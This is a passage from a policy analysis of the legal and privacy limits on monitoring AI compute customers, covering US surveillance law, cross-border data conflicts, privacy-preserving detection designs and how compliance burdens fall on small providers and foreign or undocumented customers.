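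In the United States, the main obstacle to automatic reporting is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It bars companies that offer storage or processing to the public from giving the government customer records without a subpoena, court order or warrant, apart from narrow exceptions such as consent and emergencies. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required providers to report foreign customers' large training runs within 15 days, without a subpoena. In *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, Salgado and Litt (2024) argued that the Act plainly covers cloud providers and that a regulation can't override a statute. Salgado had managed law-enforcement requests at Google, and Litt had been the top lawyer for the director of national intelligence.

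Congress could create an exception, but the act already leaves some room. It restricts sharing non-content records with governments much more than with private parties, so providers could more easily share them with each other than with a federal agency. Its disclosure limits also may not apply to a data centre that serves a single tenant, because it may not count as offering services "to the public".

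The Constitution sets a separate limit. Under the third-party doctrine of the 1970s, people generally can't expect privacy in information they give to a company, such as bank records. In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld the law that makes banks keep records, partly because the government still needed legal process to see those records. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) presents that law as a possible model for AI record-keeping.

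The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the doctrine in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). It held that police conducted a Fourth Amendment search when they obtained phone locations from Google to find a bank robber, even though Google held the data. In *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) read the decision as a two-part test of how sensitive the data are and whether the customer shared them so that the company could use them.

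By that test, a compute customer's name and bill look like bank records, since the customer provides them for the provider's use. Stored datasets and prompts look more like the emails and documents that the Court compared to location history. Telemetry is in between, because customers don't hand it over deliberately but it reveals little about anyone's private life. Courts will probably disagree about such cases, because the justices divided over how far the reasoning extends beyond location data, according to Mondaq's *The Fourth Amendment Moves To The Cloud*.

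A duty to look for violations is legally riskier than a duty to report them. American online services must report child sexual abuse material they find, but they don't have to search for it. De Mello Barreto explains that courts have upheld the law partly for that reason. If a law ordered compute providers to run a workload classifier on every customer, a court might treat the provider as the government's agent and the classifier as a government search. A duty only to report avoids this problem but gives providers a reason not to look.

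### When one country wants data on another's customers

In December 2013 the US government served Microsoft with a warrant for emails on a server in Dublin. Microsoft said the warrant didn't apply to data in Ireland, and the government answered that Microsoft could fetch the emails from inside the United States (Daskal, 2017, *Access to Data Across Borders*). Congress sided with the government in the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever they store it.

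Under the GDPR, a foreign court order doesn't justify sending personal data abroad unless it rests on an international agreement or another ground in the regulation applies. An American provider with a data centre in Frankfurt could therefore break American law by refusing an American order and European law by obeying it. China's Data Security Law goes further and forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval.

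Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies compel American providers to hand over communications of foreigners abroad. It lapsed in June 2026 after Congress failed to extend it, but collection continues under a one-year certification from March, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). CCIA and the other associations warned that also requiring American providers to keep identity files on foreigners could strain the arrangement that allows personal data to flow from Europe to the United States.

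The November 2026 export rule pressures chip suppliers to ask about a data centre's customers, which yields information from abroad without a court order, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Citigroup, Standard Chartered and three big Singaporean banks have also asked clients in South-East Asia who uses their chips, according to The Insider's *Крупные банки начали проверять дата-центры в Юго-Восточной Азии из-за новых ограничений США*, which relays Bloomberg. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that Singapore doesn't enforce American export controls but doesn't want to serve as a way around them.

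So a tenant's identity may now reach its data centre and the data centre's supplier and bank, in up to three countries. Each copy is another target for hackers and another place where a government can demand the data.

### Designs that protect customers

Each way of limiting what others learn about customers also makes detection less accurate.

| Design | Status in late 2026 | Main cost in accuracy |
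|---|---|---|
| Classify on site, release only flags | Google Cloud does this for cryptocurrency mining; a proposal for AI training | Outsiders can't check the flags or combine weak evidence |
| Report only on suspicion | Banks do this; a proposal for AI computing | The authority never learns about missed cases |
| Short retention | Crusoe keeps telemetry for 30 days; legal limits are a proposal | Evidence may be gone when a complaint arrives |
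| Pseudonymous identifiers shared between providers | A proposal | Mismatched codes hide split jobs |
| Independent auditors | Microsoft hired some for one case; a proposal for routine checks | Samples miss short jobs |
| Hardware-attested statements about a job | Chips can prove that they are genuine; statements about AI training are a proposal | They answer only questions fixed in advance |

On-site classification reduces exposure the most. For a customer with 4,000 GPUs, nine counters on each GPU produce about 3.1 billion readings a day, which the provider could reduce to a single yes-or-no answer. But if a customer splits a job evenly between two providers, both might answer no, and nobody could combine the underlying evidence. Providers could partly address this by also releasing a count of operations, which reveals little about content but is a trade secret.

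Reporting on suspicion has a similar weakness. Heim and colleagues suggest letting regulators request high-level figures on computing use, while keeping details confidential unless an investigation or court case requires them. They also suggest publishing anonymised totals, which can show how much computing an industry uses but can't identify a violation.

The provider could delete raw readings after 30 days and keep only a daily summary for each customer, giving the number of chips and the share of windows that looked like training. These summaries would be enough to add up a 90-day run. But when someone discovers a new way to disguise training, the provider couldn't run an improved classifier on the deleted readings.

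Pseudonyms give customers only limited privacy. If providers replaced each company's registration number with a scrambled code, the number could still be recovered. British company numbers, for example, have eight characters, mostly digits, so an ordinary computer could scramble all of the roughly 100 million possibilities within minutes and find the match. A secret key would prevent this, but some trusted body would have to hold it. Even a perfect code couldn't hide the identity of a customer with 40,000 GPUs, because only a few companies could be using that many. EU law would still treat an individual's code as personal data for anyone able to link it back to that person.

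Staged disclosure protects privacy somewhat. In the *Chatrie* case, Google first gave the police anonymous locations, then more detail on a shorter list, and names only at the end. A compute regulator could likewise see coded totals first and request names only above a threshold. The Court treated the collection of locations as a search despite these stages, so staging doesn't replace a warrant where the law requires one.

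Independent auditors can spare customers continuous monitoring by making random spot checks. If an auditor checks a random tenth of all days, the chance of never examining a 90-day training run is 0.9^90, or less than 1 in 10,000. A one-day job escapes inspection 90 percent of the time. Spot checks are therefore almost as accurate as continuous monitoring for large runs, provided the test can recognise them, but much less accurate for small-scale misuse. Using an auditor also gives one more organisation access to secrets.

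Attestation could in principle avoid much of this trade-off. The chip would sign a statement, such as "this job used fewer than 10^25 operations", and the provider would learn nothing else. Heim and colleagues expect confidential computing to make such proofs possible with more research. The signature would only be as trustworthy as the chip and its measurement, and older chips couldn't be used. Even a truthful statement about one job wouldn't show whether the customer had continued it elsewhere.

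For AI misuse generally, de Mello Barreto also suggests legal safeguards: a ban on using the data for other purposes, independent oversight boards, and a right to sue over improper access. These safeguards reduce the harm from collecting data without making detection less accurate. But they depend on enforcement and don't protect data that a thief has already copied.

### Who bears the burden

Compliance has fixed costs, so it takes a larger share of revenue from small providers. One member of the Internet Infrastructure Coalition estimated that a small company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up identity checks. One million dollars is 20 percent of annual revenue for a provider with $5 million in sales, and 0.02 percent for one with $5 billion. Small providers could pay less by buying the checks from a specialist, but then another company would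 have copies of their customers' passports.

Foreign customers bear more of the burden than American ones. The 2024 proposal required long retention only for foreigners. The 2026 rule depends on where a company is headquartered, and the restricted countries include Lebanon, Cambodia and Afghanistan as well as China. A Lebanese start-up that rents 20 GPUs is far below the limit, but a cautious data centre might still refuse it because checking its owners costs more than its business is worth. Data centres could be similarly reluctant to serve academic researchers with foreign funding or several affiliations.

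People without standard documents may have no way to pass an identity check. An American citizen may not have a passport, and a government may have cancelled an exile's passport. Dissidents and journalists may have valid papers but good reason not to leave copies with a company that a government can force to hand them over. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition expected the 2024 proposal to be especially harmful to users under repressive regimes.

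Providers could accept a university or aid organisation as a guarantor, or let anyone rent a few GPUs without documents. The second option would help nearly everyone in this position, since few of them need a large cluster, but it would also help fraudsters who need only one server.
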